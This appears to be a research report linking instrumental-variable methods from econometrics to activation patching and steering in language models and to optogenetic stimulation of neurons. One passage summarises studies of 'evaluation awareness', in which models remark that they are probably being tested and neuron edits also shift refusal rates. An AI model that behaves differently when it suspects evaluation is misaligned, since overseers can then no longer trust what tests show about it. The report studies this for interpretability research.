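# Weak-instrument diagnostics from econometrics applied to interventions on neural networks

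## Instrumental variables and activation interventions: the background

An instrumental variable is something that shifts a supposed cause and has no other connection with the outcome. Economists use such variables to estimate the effects of causes they cannot assign, such as years of schooling. An activation intervention is a change that a researcher makes to the numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input, to find out which of those numbers affect its output. In both cases, the investigator can change one thing but wants to know the effect of another.

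An economist studying how an extra year of school affects wages cannot assign people extra years of school. Similarly, a researcher studying whether a language model uses the concept "the subject is plural" when it picks a verb cannot set that concept directly. She can change the model's activations, a list of several thousand numbers, and hope that the concept changes with them. Econometricians have spent decades developing tests for whether an instrument shifts the variable of interest too weakly to support a conclusion. No published study seems to have applied those tests to activation interventions in language models, so this report relies on published work for each field and derives the connection between them.

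### Schooling, wages and quarter of birth

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, traces the methods to the 1920s and explains why economists needed them. Statisticians of that period started from agricultural experiments, in which the experimenter assigned fertilisers to plots at random. Economists studied people and firms, who choose their own treatments, and those who choose a treatment tend to differ from those who don't even before they receive it.

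Schooling is the standard case. People with more of it earn more, but pupils who find school easy may both stay longer and earn more in any job. Ability is then a confounder, a common cause of schooling and wages, and a plain comparison of wages credits schooling with some of ability's work. In symbols, let D be a man's years of schooling (the treatment) and Y the logarithm of his weekly wage (the outcome), each measured as a deviation from its average so that no constants clutter the equation:

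Y = βD + U

Here β is the effect of one more year of school, and U is everything else that affects wages. In a large sample, ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line through data, gives β + Cov(D, U)/Var(D). If U includes ability and able people stay in school longer, the second term is positive, and more data does not shrink it.

It would help to find a reason for staying in school that has nothing to do with ability. Angrist and Krueger (1991), in *Does Compulsory School Attendance Affect Schooling and Earnings?*, used the time of year when people were born. Most American school districts required a child to have turned six by 1 January of the school year, so children with birthdays early in the year started older. In the 1960 census, boys born in the first quarter entered first grade at 6.45 years on average, and boys born in the fourth quarter at 6.07. The law then let pupils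 leave on a birthday, usually the sixteenth or seventeenth. A boy born in January who left as soon as he could had therefore completed less schooling than a boy born in December who did the same. Enrolment figures fit this account. In April 1960, in states with a leaving age of sixteen, enrolment was 4.5 percentage points lower among pupils who had already turned sixteen than among slightly younger ones. In states with a higher leaving age, the gap was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

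Quarter of birth is the instrument, Z. Let Z equal 1 for men born in the first quarter and 0 for everyone else (again as a deviation from its average), and write its effect on schooling as

D = πZ + V

where π is the first stage and V holds all the other causes of schooling, ability among them. Three assumptions let Z stand in for an experiment:

- Relevance: the instrument changes the treatment, so π is not zero.
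- Independence: the instrument varies as if at random, unrelated to the other causes of the treatment and the outcome. Able and less able children must be spread evenly over the calendar.
- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. A January birthday must not raise or lower wages by any route except schooling.

Data can directly test only relevance. In the lecture slides *IV*, Cunningham (2026) tells students that judging the other two assumptions requires knowing how the world works. Angrist and Krueger did offer some indirect evidence for exclusion. College graduates had stayed in school well past the point where the law required it, so if quarter of birth affected wages only through compulsory schooling, graduates' wages should not vary with it, and they did not. A later comment, *On the Validity of Season of Birth as an Instrument*, presents evidence against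 exclusion, reporting that the association between quarter of birth and earnings in these samples is too strong for school attendance laws to explain fully. If that is right, quarter of birth also affects wages in some other way, and this well-known instrument violates an assumption that no first-stage test can check.

Suppose for now that all three assumptions hold. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

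Y = β(πZ + V) + U = βπZ + (βV + U)

Nothing in the last bracket correlates with Z, because Z varies as if at random and has no route of its own to Y. So the effect of the instrument on the outcome, which econometricians call the reduced form and write here as ρ, equals βπ. Dividing by the first stage leaves the effect of interest:

β = ρ/π

This is the Wald ratio. When the instrument takes only two values, it is the difference in mean outcome between the two groups divided by the difference in their mean treatment. Among men born in 1920–29, Angrist and Krueger found that those born in the first quarter had log wages 0.00898 lower and 0.1256 fewer years of school, on average, than those born later in the year. The ratio is 0.0715, or a wage gain of roughly 7 percent per year of schooling, compared with 0.0801 from ordinary least squares. For men born in 1930–39, the ratio was 0.1020 and the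 least-squares estimate 0.0709. Neither gap between the methods was statistically significant, and the second is in the opposite direction to what ability bias would predict. The ratio is also much less precise than least squares. In the older cohort, its standard error was 0.0219, some fifty times that of least squares, even with almost 250,000 men in the sample.

Two-stage least squares extends the Wald ratio to several instruments and to control variables. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025) describes regressing the treatment on the instruments, then regressing the outcome on the fitted values. The fitted values contain only the part of schooling that the instruments predict, which under the assumptions is unrelated to ability. With a single instrument and no controls, the procedure gives exactly the Wald ratio. Angrist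 and Krueger let the effect of quarter of birth vary by birth year, which gave them more instruments, and their estimate for the older cohort was 0.077.

All of this depends on the denominator of the ratio. In any finite sample, even a perfect instrument correlates slightly with U and V by chance. Keane and Neal (2021), in *A New Perspective on Weak Instruments*, show what these chance correlations do when the instrument is weak, meaning that π is near zero. The denominator is then mostly noise. It can be close to zero, which makes the estimate very large, or have the wrong sign, which reverses the sign of the estimate's error. The estimates also move towards the least-squares answer that the instrument was supposed to correct, and when π is exactly zero, the median estimate has the full least-squares bias. The computed standard errors are smallest in the samples where the estimate has moved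 furthest in that direction, so bad estimates look precise. A large sample doesn't fix a first stage that is only just significant, because a smaller π can reach significance in a larger sample. Cunningham calls quarter of birth a "bent coin" because it changes schooling by only about a tenth of a year.

### What researchers change inside a network

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that later layers use. These numbers are called hidden activations because they are neither input nor output. The main components of a transformer, the design behind current language models, are attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and small feed-forward networks called MLPs. Each component adds its result to a running total called the residual stream.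 At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called its logit. Researchers often summarise the model's behaviour by a logit difference, the score of one answer minus the score of a competing one.

Measuring an intervention's effect is much easier for these experimenters than for economists, who cannot observe the same man with two different birthdays. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a model can process the same sentence twice, once with an edit and once without, and the difference between the outputs is the effect of the edit on that sentence. No unobserved trait, such as a pupil's ability, influences which activations the researcher overwrites. Problems arise when the researcher describes the edit as a change to a concept.

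Activation patching is the most common edit. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with the value it had in another run and records how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses factual recall as an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the output of one MLP layer with the saved values, and measures how far the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" move. Repeating this for every MLP layer shows which layers matter for this fact.

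The choice of the other prompt determines what such an experiment can find. The two sentences above differ in little but the landmark, so a large effect points to activations that process the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the model's handling of the language. The direction of patching also matters. Copying activations from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not tests whether they are enough to restore it. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, disabling only one of them changes nothing.

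A patching effect is also measured in one particular state of the network and may differ in another. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head whose replacement moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Patching one place at a time cannot, in general, answer this question.

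Steering uses no single donor run. The researcher adds a fixed direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at some layer, v the steering vector and α the strength of the push. The usual recipe for v is a difference of averages. One collects activations on prompts that express the concept and on prompts that do not, and subtracts the second average from the first. In the version that *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) follows, 5 pairs of contrasting prompts, each applied to 100 questions, yield 500 differences per layer to average. Researchers have reported directions of this sort for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, among other concepts.

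*AutoLexSteer* (2026), for example, builds vectors meant to turn one word into another, such as making a model continue with "bank" where it would otherwise have produced "treasury". The paper also warns that, for steering in general, the two sets of prompts should differ only in the target concept but in practice often differ in length, syntax, answer format and shared vocabulary as well. The subtraction keeps all of these differences, so a vector named after the concept may instead encode one of them.

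One way to check an edit is to try to read the concept off the edited activation with a probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the input from an activation, such as whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural. Researchers also use probes to construct edits. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) worked with BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the grammatical answer is "locks". In one family of methods, they trained a probe for the subject's number, adjusted the activation at the blank until the probe predicted plural, and then ran the rest of the model. If BERT relies on its representation of number, it should now favour "lock".

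An edit built from a probe will produce the intended output from that probe, so Canby and colleagues judged the result with validation probes, which are further classifiers trained on separate sentences. They used these to compute two scores. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the targeted concept. It is 1 if the validation probe predicts "plural" with certainty, and lower the further the prediction is from that. Selectivity measures how little the edit changed anything else. In the example, "keys" is plural whatever the edit does to "boy", so a selective edit leaves the prediction for "keys" unchanged. Every method they tried had a trade-off between the two scores. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same kind of scoring to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

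Validation probes are the closest this field has to a measurement of D, but they are imperfect. A classifier can extract a property from an activation even if the model does not use that property.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

A drug may act on a disease and also cause headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. Vig and colleagues borrow this example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The total effect of the drug is the whole change it causes in the patient's health. The indirect effect is the part that comes through the aspirin, and the direct effect is the rest. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces part or all of its effect.

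Vig and colleagues' language-model version starts from the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 percent and "she" about 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They express this total effect as a proportional increase of 92.6. To test one neuron as a possible mediator, they measure its direct and indirect effects separately. For the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold the neuron at the value it had for "nurse". For the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". The second operation is an activation patch, so researchers interpret patching results in terms of mediation. In this study the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total, but this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network, where one part's effect can depend on the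 state of another.

The exclusion restriction requires that the instrument affect the outcome only through the treatment. This condition is hard to meet in a transformer when the instrument is a change of prompt and the treatment is the activation of one component. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) observe that the residual stream carries information past every component by construction, so a changed prompt can always affect the output without going through the component being studied. Editing the activations directly leaves the prompt unchanged, but the edit can still affect the output without acting through the concept it targets.

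### From the edit to the concept

Suppose a researcher adds a "plural" vector to a model's activations and the logit difference between "lock" and "locks" rises by 2 (an invented number). She has measured the effect of adding the vector. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate what such a measurement can establish. If editing a layer makes a model refuse more often, the experiment supports the claim that edits at that layer change refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the layer contains the model's refusal mechanism.

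Some edits do appear to change the variable they are named after. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models to track a hidden state through a sequence of moves and write it down after each one. They then altered the internal representation of one written state and left the visible text alone. If the edit changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the altered state and give the result determined by the task's rules. The model gave that result 80 percent of the time in one version of the task and 91 percent in the other, compared with about 2 percent after edits of the same rank in random directions.

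Ordinary steering fared differently in the same study. Shih and colleagues steered a Llama model towards translating English into Spanish after examples with shuffled translations, so that "dog" might go with "gato". The steering vector worked, but it was 26 times as large as the typical difference between the model's activations on shuffled and correct examples. When they scaled it down to that natural size, it had almost no effect. Transplanting the activation from a correct prompt at that layer alone had less than 2 percent of the effect of transplanting it at all the remaining layers. When they steered a Qwen model towards the past tense, the effective vector was 77 times the natural size. Both models gave the desired answers, but steering did not recreate the internal state they reach at that layer when they do the task unaided.

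In instrumental-variables terms, the researcher with the "plural" vector has estimated the reduced form, which is the vector's effect on the output. She does not yet know the first stage, which is how far the vector moved the concept she meant to change, or how much of its effect bypassed that concept. She therefore can't yet use the change in output to infer the concept's own effect.

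## When an activation intervention is an instrument and when it is the treatment

The researcher with the "plural" vector needs a first stage because her claim is about plurality. If she had claimed only that a certain activation affects the verb, she would have set that activation directly, and the change in output would have been her answer. The same edit can therefore be a treatment or an instrument, depending on the claim. If she edits the prompt and makes a claim about an activation, the prompt is the instrument. This classification is derived from the two literatures.

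### Replacing the activation that the claim concerns

Take the sentence "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door" again. Suppose the researcher overwrites the activation at the blank with the one from "the boys with the keys [MASK] the door", and claims that this activation affects the choice between "locks" and "lock". Normally the prompt determines the activation, and it also affects the output by other routes. Her edit cuts the link from prompt to activation and puts a value of her choosing in its place:

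chosen value → activation → output

When a researcher sets a variable in a network to a constant, the constant replaces the mechanism that would otherwise determine the variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this a hard intervention. In the language of instruments, every input sentence assigned to the treatment receives it. The first stage is exactly 1 and has no sampling error, so the instrument's strength needs no test, and the Wald ratio is the effect on the output. The paper contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, whose small-scale variables nobody can measure or manipulate perfectly.

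An activation intervention is the treatment only when the claim is about the activation that the experimenter overwrote. Kadu and colleagues consider two attention heads, A and B, where A's output feeds B. The experimenter sets A's output, but the network then recomputes B's, so patching A is only an instrument for a claim about B.

Their argument needs a little algebra. Summarise the two outputs by the numbers a and b, and suppose that B's recomputed value is b = ma + c. Patching A alone only ever reaches points on that line. Patching B alone leaves A at its original value a₀. Now consider the expression

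(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The interaction is zero at every point that either experiment reaches, so adding any multiple of it to a theory of how the heads affect the logit difference would not change how well the theory fits the single-patch results. Detecting such an interaction requires setting both heads at once. Kadu and colleagues did this with two connected heads in a GPT-2 small circuit that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62 percent of its typical size. The single-patch estimate carried over well in this case, but they call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude from mediation analysis that the indirect effect estimated by patching also includes interactions with other components. They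 recommend using those interactions as a diagnostic because no choice of estimator reliably removes them.

### Moving a concept by editing activations

Suppose instead that she adds the "plural" vector and claims that the model uses the subject's number to choose the verb. The vector changes the activation, the activation encodes the concept, and the concept affects the verb. But the vector may also change other things in the same activation:

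steering → activation → "plural" → verb

steering → activation → something else → verb

Steering is now an instrument for the concept, and the lower path violates the exclusion restriction. An effect that takes this path is an off-target effect. The rest of the argument uses this case as its running example, with these definitions:

- Z is 1 when steering is on and 0 when it is off.
- D is a validation probe's reading of "plural", the probability it gives to a plural subject after any edit.
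- Y is the logit of "lock" minus the logit of "locks".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering raises the average probe reading D from 0.1 to 0.6 and the average logit difference Y from −3 to −1 over a set of sentences with singular subjects. The first stage π is then 0.5, the reduced form ρ is 2, and the Wald ratio ρ/π is 4. If the exclusion restriction holds and the relationship between D and Y is linear, raising the probe reading from 0 to 1 would raise the logit difference by 4.

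Z always means the instrument here, which can confuse readers who go on to the probing literature. Canby and colleagues, who supplied the sentence about the boy, write Z for the concept, with one subscript for the subject's grammatical number and another for that of the nearby noun "keys". *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* also uses Z for linguistic properties.

The same problem arises in survey experiments when researchers can assign a message but can't control what people believe it is. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a campaign outreach experiment that used random assignment to AI or human outreach as an instrument for the source respondents perceived. In the American sample, 95.2 percent of those assigned to AI outreach identified the source correctly, but only 65.1 percent of those assigned to human outreach did. The questions about the source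 came at the end of a long survey, so some people who answered incorrectly may have been affected by the source at the time and later forgotten it. Similarly, a probe can miss a change that affects the model.

The lower path seems to matter a lot in language models. Some models remark in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and earlier studies found that steering this "evaluation awareness" also changed how often models refused harmful requests. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, object that the steering vector may overlap with directions that affect refusal directly. The steering results are consistent with either an effect of evaluation awareness on refusal or a direct effect of the vector.

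Feng and colleagues then edited individual neurons. They found the 5,000 whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the same reasoning, and held each at its average activity in the rest. Across models and benchmarks, the share of runs that mentioned a test fell from 12.6–51.8 percent to at most 1.4 percent, which is a very strong first stage. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in runs that had never mentioned a test, and the disappearance of the remarks explained only 4 to 10 percent of the fall. When they repeated the edit but preserved the part of the neurons' output that pointed along a refusal direction, refusals recovered by about half while the remarks stayed suppressed.

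If awareness and refusal are separate variables, it would be a large mistake to attribute the whole fall in refusals to lower awareness, even if the first stage is strong. Feng and colleagues conclude that these neurons combine awareness and refusal.

### Moving an activation by editing the prompt

Now the researcher changes "boy" to "boys" in the prompt and makes a claim about the activation at the blank. The prompt affects that activation, which affects the verb, but it also affects every other activation that depends on the changed word:

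prompt → activation at the blank → verb

prompt → all the other activations → verb

The first stage will often be strong here, but exclusion would require the indirect effect through the activation to equal the total effect, a condition Geiger and colleagues call complete mediation.

Suppose the new prompt raises Y by 6 and raises one coordinate of the activation by 3. The Wald ratio is 2 per unit. She then patches that coordinate alone, again raising it by 3, and Y rises by only 1.5, or 0.5 per unit. The ratio was four times too large because it included the prompt's effects on Y through every other route. In a network she can always run this second experiment, which economists usually can't, so she has little reason to rely on the ratio for a claim about an activation.

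A prompt can also be an instrument for a concept. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) uses a prompt that states a mathematical concept and records whether the model then solves a problem. The paper explicitly does not claim to set the internal concept state exactly. It defends the procedure by analogy with giving a patient a drug, which is an intervention whatever the drug does inside the body. The analogy holds for the effect of the prompt but does not establish the effect of the concept. The paper acknowledges that a prompt may bring in two related concepts, in which case the estimate mixes their effects.

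### Both outcomes for every sentence

The researcher can run the model on every sentence twice. Dᵢ(1) and Dᵢ(0) are the probe's readings on sentence i with steering on and off, and Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) are the corresponding logit differences. Econometricians call these potential outcomes and normally see only one of each pair, but she sees both.

Independence, which economists have to argue for, now holds by construction because the steered and unsteered groups contain the same sentences. She can also list the sentences whose reading changed. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025) explains that, with ordinary data, researchers can estimate how many people's treatment the instrument changed and what those people's observed characteristics are, but generally cannot identify the individuals.

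Running both versions does not remove sampling error, because a different sample of sentences would have given her somewhat different averages. When a model writes long answers and chooses words partly at random, the two runs also produce increasingly different text, and later differences may come from the new words rather than directly from the edit. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by feeding the same recorded text through the model with and without the edit, so that only the edit could change the probe's reading.

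D and Y are also still confounded. Across ordinary sentences, the probe's reading and the verb scores have common causes. For example, the plural noun "keys" may shift both towards the plural. Joshi and colleagues make this point about refusal, where an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activation under study and the refusal.

The paired runs give a change in D and a change in Y for each sentence, but the correlation between these changes is confounded too. If the vector disturbs short sentences more, it may move the probe further there and also disturb the verb scores more by an off-target route. The two changes would then be correlated even in a model that did not use the subject's number. The Wald ratio avoids this comparison by using only the average changes, but it still needs the exclusion restriction.

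The verb scores with the vector added but the concept held at "singular" would isolate the off-target effect, but neither run provides them. She could hold an activation at its old value, but to hold a concept she would have to know exactly which part of the activation encodes it. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that claims about what a model would have done under an intervention nobody has run are largely unverifiable without further supervision.

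### Is "plural" a variable?

Economists can get years of schooling from a census, but there is no comparable record of whether a model represents a sentence's subject as singular or plural. The treatment D is therefore only a probe's output, and researchers disagree about whether that output measures a well-defined variable.

Geiger and colleagues provide the best possible case. In their theory, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm, here "find the subject's number, then choose the matching verb", and a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm describes the network if intervening on the activations has the same effect, under this map, as intervening on the corresponding variables. If swapping the "number" part of the activation between "the boy" and "the boys" always swaps the verb as the algorithm predicts, then "plural" has a definite meaning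 inside this network, namely whatever that part of the activation encodes.

Steering is weaker evidence on this view because a steering vector can push activations to values that no input produces. It may even alter a part of the network that has the same value for every input. Such an edit might control the verb without showing how the model normally chooses it.

The definition depends heavily on which maps one allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. They also built such maps for untrained language models with random weights. On the two-person task that Kadu and colleagues used, swaps in these models produced the algorithm's predicted result 100 percent of the time. Allowing only linear maps blocks the trivial matches, but the conclusion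 then depends on the network encoding its concepts linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not encoded that way. I think this is a serious objection to "the" plural variable, but a much weaker one to a variable defined by a stated, simple probe.

The choice of sentences matters as much as the choice of map. Joshi and colleagues argue that an experimenter can separate concepts only if they vary separately in the cases she examines. If every plural subject in her sentences ends in "s", no experiment on those sentences can distinguish a variable for number from a variable for that ending. Adding sentences with irregular plurals, such as "children" and "mice", could make it possible to tell the two apart.

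*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes a method, with checks that can fail, for social scientists who want to know how one property of a text, such as a respectful tone, affects its readers. The researcher collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in that property and looks for a few directions that account for the differences in a model's activations. The researcher then checks whether different halves of the pairs give the same directions, whether movement along them tracks independent ratings of the property, and whether it also tracks nuisance variables such as length. If the checks fail, the result is that no clean direction was found, and the researcher should not claim to have isolated the concept. Even if they succeed, Sood describes the result as the effect of a learned coordinate in one model, not of the human concept in general.

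Reducing thousands of activation values to one number can also violate the exclusion restriction. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) examines the common practice of compressing a complicated treatment into a short summary before running two-stage least squares. If the compression ignores the instrument, it may discard directions that the instrument moves. The instrument then affects the outcome through directions that the measured treatment leaves out. A probe trained on unsteered activations carries the same risk. The paper proposes using the instrument to guide the summary, but this would work poorly for steering, because D would tend to measure whatever the steering vector changes instead of "plural".

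Feng and colleagues' probe, which they trained to detect unspoken evaluation awareness, illustrates how uncertain D can be. Given one text from a test and one from ordinary use, it would rank them correctly about 81 percent of the time. On prompts where the model had not yet begun to reason, editing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but editing as many random neurons lowered it by 1.07. They note that the drop indicates reduced awareness only if the probe captures awareness correctly. Similarly, if steering with the "plural" vector changes the probe's score without changing what the model uses, π comes out too large and the estimated effect of the concept too small.

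### Stating the assumptions

Researchers can disagree about this productively only if papers state their assumptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) chose ten papers on the internal workings of neural networks and checked whether they stated their identification assumptions. These are the conditions that must hold for the data to determine the causal effect, as exclusion must for the Wald ratio. One coder assessed each paper. None of the papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a performance measure, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needed.

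A second audit, in which two coders assessed 30 papers, also found no such section. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and abstracts seldom list a paper's sections. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with a score of 0.26 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a performance measure for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu did not choose either sample at random and do not offer the counts as estimates for the whole field. The first audit is better evidence because it drew on the main texts, but it covered only ten papers.

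Joshi and colleagues looked at a similar problem in 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

Lin and Liu take their remedy from econometrics, where authors routinely state what their causal estimates depend on. They want authors to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. In the main text, authors should number their assumptions, give a test or sensitivity analysis for each (or at least state what finding would count against it), and explain how the conclusions change if one fails. Lin and Liu say they are not importing instrumental variables or any other particular framework, but one assumption they list for activation patching, that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, is close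 to an exclusion restriction.

Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and they reply that their rule covers only papers that use causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature, and they reply that they ask only for assumptions the experiments already require. The third is that the new sections would become boilerplate. They reply that reviewers should learn to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones, and that templates would help. This answer is weaker, because templates could just as easily make boilerplate quicker to write.

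### Existing uses of instruments

No published study seems to treat an intervention on a trained language model's activations as an instrument for a concept. The nearest work, *OrthoFormer* (Luo, 2026), introduces a transformer architecture that uses its own earlier hidden states as instruments for later ones. It aims to reduce bias from a hidden common cause that persists over time and affects successive states. A state from several steps back still predicts the recent state but is less correlated with the current disturbance. If the common cause keeps a fraction r of its value at each step, the remaining bias from an instrument k steps back shrinks in proportion to rᵏ.

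Instruments taken from further back are weaker, a problem econometricians would recognise. The first-stage F statistic, which measures how clearly the instrument moves the treatment, fell by roughly a factor of ten for every two extra steps. Luo's experiments also used only synthetic data from one simple process. Because the instruments are states the network produces without an experimenter setting them, they lack the controlled assignment that makes steering attractive as an instrument.

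*IV Co-Scientist* (2026) connects the two fields in the opposite direction, using language-model agents to propose and criticise candidate instruments for studies of other subjects. The closest precedents for using interventions on neurons as instruments come from neuroscience, where researchers have used light to stimulate living cells.

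## Light stimulation as an instrument for biological neurons

Neuroscientists who want to know how one neuron affects another have much the same problem as economists, because they record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain, and any unrecorded neuron may drive both of the ones under study. Optogenetics at least lets them change the activity of one of the two. They genetically modify neurons to make opsins, proteins that respond to light, so that a flash makes those neurons more likely to fire a spike, the brief electrical pulse with which neurons signal to one another.

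A flash changes only the probability of a spike. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a flash that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.3. On average, one flash in ten adds a spike, so the average effect of a flash on a downstream neuron is a tenth of the effect of a spike. Dividing by the first stage of 0.1 recovers the effect of a spike. In a simulation in *A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains* (2024), two unconnected neurons that shared an input remained strongly correlated when one was stimulated. The correlation would have disappeared if stimulation had fully determined when that neuron fired.

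### Why light cannot isolate one neuron

If the light reached only one neuron, it would be a good instrument for that neuron's activity. However, light from an optical fibre usually reaches many:

light → neuron A → neuron C

light → neuron B → neuron C

The second path violates the exclusion restriction for A. If C fires after a flash, the experimenter can't tell which of the stimulated neurons caused it.

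Lepperød and colleagues calculate that light from a fibre produces more total activation among neurons half a millimetre away than among those a tenth of a millimetre away. The intensity of the light falls roughly with the square of the distance from the fibre, while the number of neurons at that distance grows with the square. The two would cancel if each neuron's response were proportional to the light it received, but the response falls more slowly than the light does, so the greater number of distant neurons outweighs their weaker responses. Published recordings with a fibre at different distances fit this pattern. Dimmer light doesn't solve the problem, because it still affects many distant neurons and makes any effect harder to detect.

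Light can still be an instrument if the treatment includes everything the light excites. *An instrumental variable method for point processes* (Jiang, Chen and Ding, 2023) reanalysed an experiment in which researchers shone one-second flashes on the olfactory bulb, the first brain region to process smells. Eight mice each had ten trials with a flash and ten without. The treatment was the whole bulb's activity, and the outcome was activity in the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the bulb. Exclusion then requires only that the light affect the cortex through no other route.

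Since spikes occur over time, Jiang and colleagues replaced the two averages in the Wald ratio with two time courses and divided one by the other at each frequency. They estimated that a spike in the bulb raises cortical activity for less than a tenth of a second, then lowers it until about 0.4 seconds after the spike. This agreed with the original experimenters' conclusions, while the result of an analysis that assumed no confounding did not.

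### A neuron that has just fired

To study a single neuron, Lepperød and colleagues needed something that changed its response to the light but not its neighbours' responses. They used the refractory period, the short time after a spike when no stimulus can make a neuron fire again. A flash during this period excites the neighbours as usual but not this neuron. Comparing these flashes with flashes that arrive when the neuron can fire shows the effect of its missing spike.

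The comparison works only if being refractory is unrelated to the state of the rest of the network. Lepperød and colleagues argue that this is approximately true over a few milliseconds, because overall network activity changes slowly and the exact time of a spike is very hard to predict.

Every trial contains a flash. In this report's notation, the variables are:

- Z is 1 if the upstream neuron is ready when the flash arrives, and 0 if it fired in the preceding 2 milliseconds. (The paper codes Z the other way round.)
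- D is 1 if the upstream neuron fires in the 2 milliseconds after the flash begins.
- Y is 1 if the downstream neuron fires in the 2 milliseconds after that.

The Wald ratio is then

β = [mean Y when ready − mean Y when refractory] / [mean D when ready − mean D when refractory]

A refractory neuron never responds, so the last term is zero and the first stage is the share of flashes to which a ready neuron responds. In a hypothetical example, B responds to 80 percent of flashes when ready, and C fires after 30 percent of flashes when B is ready and 14 percent when B is refractory. The ratio is (0.30 − 0.14)/0.8 = 0.2, so a spike in B raises C's probability of firing by 0.2. If C fires equally often whether A is ready or refractory, A's estimated effect is zero.

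Lepperød and colleagues simulated this case. The light stimulated A and B, but only B was connected to C, and all three neurons also received fluctuating background input. They compared the instrument with two common methods: cross-correlation, which measures how often C fires shortly after A, and ordinary regression, which compares C's activity after flashes that did and did not make A fire. Both methods wrongly indicated that A drives C. The instrument recovered B's effect but gave a slightly negative estimate for A.

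The estimate was negative because A's refractoriness was not quite random. During a busy period, A is more likely to have just fired and C is more likely to fire. C is more active in the trials where A is refractory, so A appears to suppress C.

The remedy was difference-in-differences, another method from econometrics. It subtracts each neuron's activity in the window 2 milliseconds earlier, which removes any background activity that is the same in both windows. With this correction, the estimate for A was close to zero and the estimate for B remained positive.

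The correction complicates any test of the instrument's strength. The paper does not report this, but it follows from the paper's definitions. The earlier window for the upstream neuron also determines whether that neuron is refractory, so a refractory neuron always fired in it and a ready neuron never did. If a ready neuron responds to a share p of flashes, the first stage is p before the correction and 1 + p after it. The corrected first stage therefore looks strong even if the light does nothing and the estimate comes entirely from spontaneous spikes. A researcher would have to test p itself to find out whether the light contributes.

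### Errors and the cost in data

Lepperød and colleagues then simulated 480 larger networks, stimulating five neurons in each. For connections that were excitatory or absent, the combined method had significantly smaller errors than cross-correlation or regression, even when regression had the same difference-in-differences correction. In another set of simulations, cross-correlation seemed to improve as confounding grew, but only because its estimates for every connection shrank towards zero.

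Regression with difference-in-differences best estimated the strength of inhibitory connections, which make the downstream neuron less likely to fire. The instrument was worse than the other methods at detecting whether these connections existed. An inhibitory neuron can only prevent a spike that would otherwise have happened, and most of the time neurons aren't spiking.

The paper's abstract describes the signal from refractoriness as "weak". One reason may be that the simulated neurons fired about ten times a second, so by a rough calculation each would be refractory for only about 2 percent of flashes. Even if p is large, the comparison depends on those few trials. The method needed about a million trials to converge, which would take about 14 hours of continuous stimulation at the simulation's average of one flash every 50 milliseconds.

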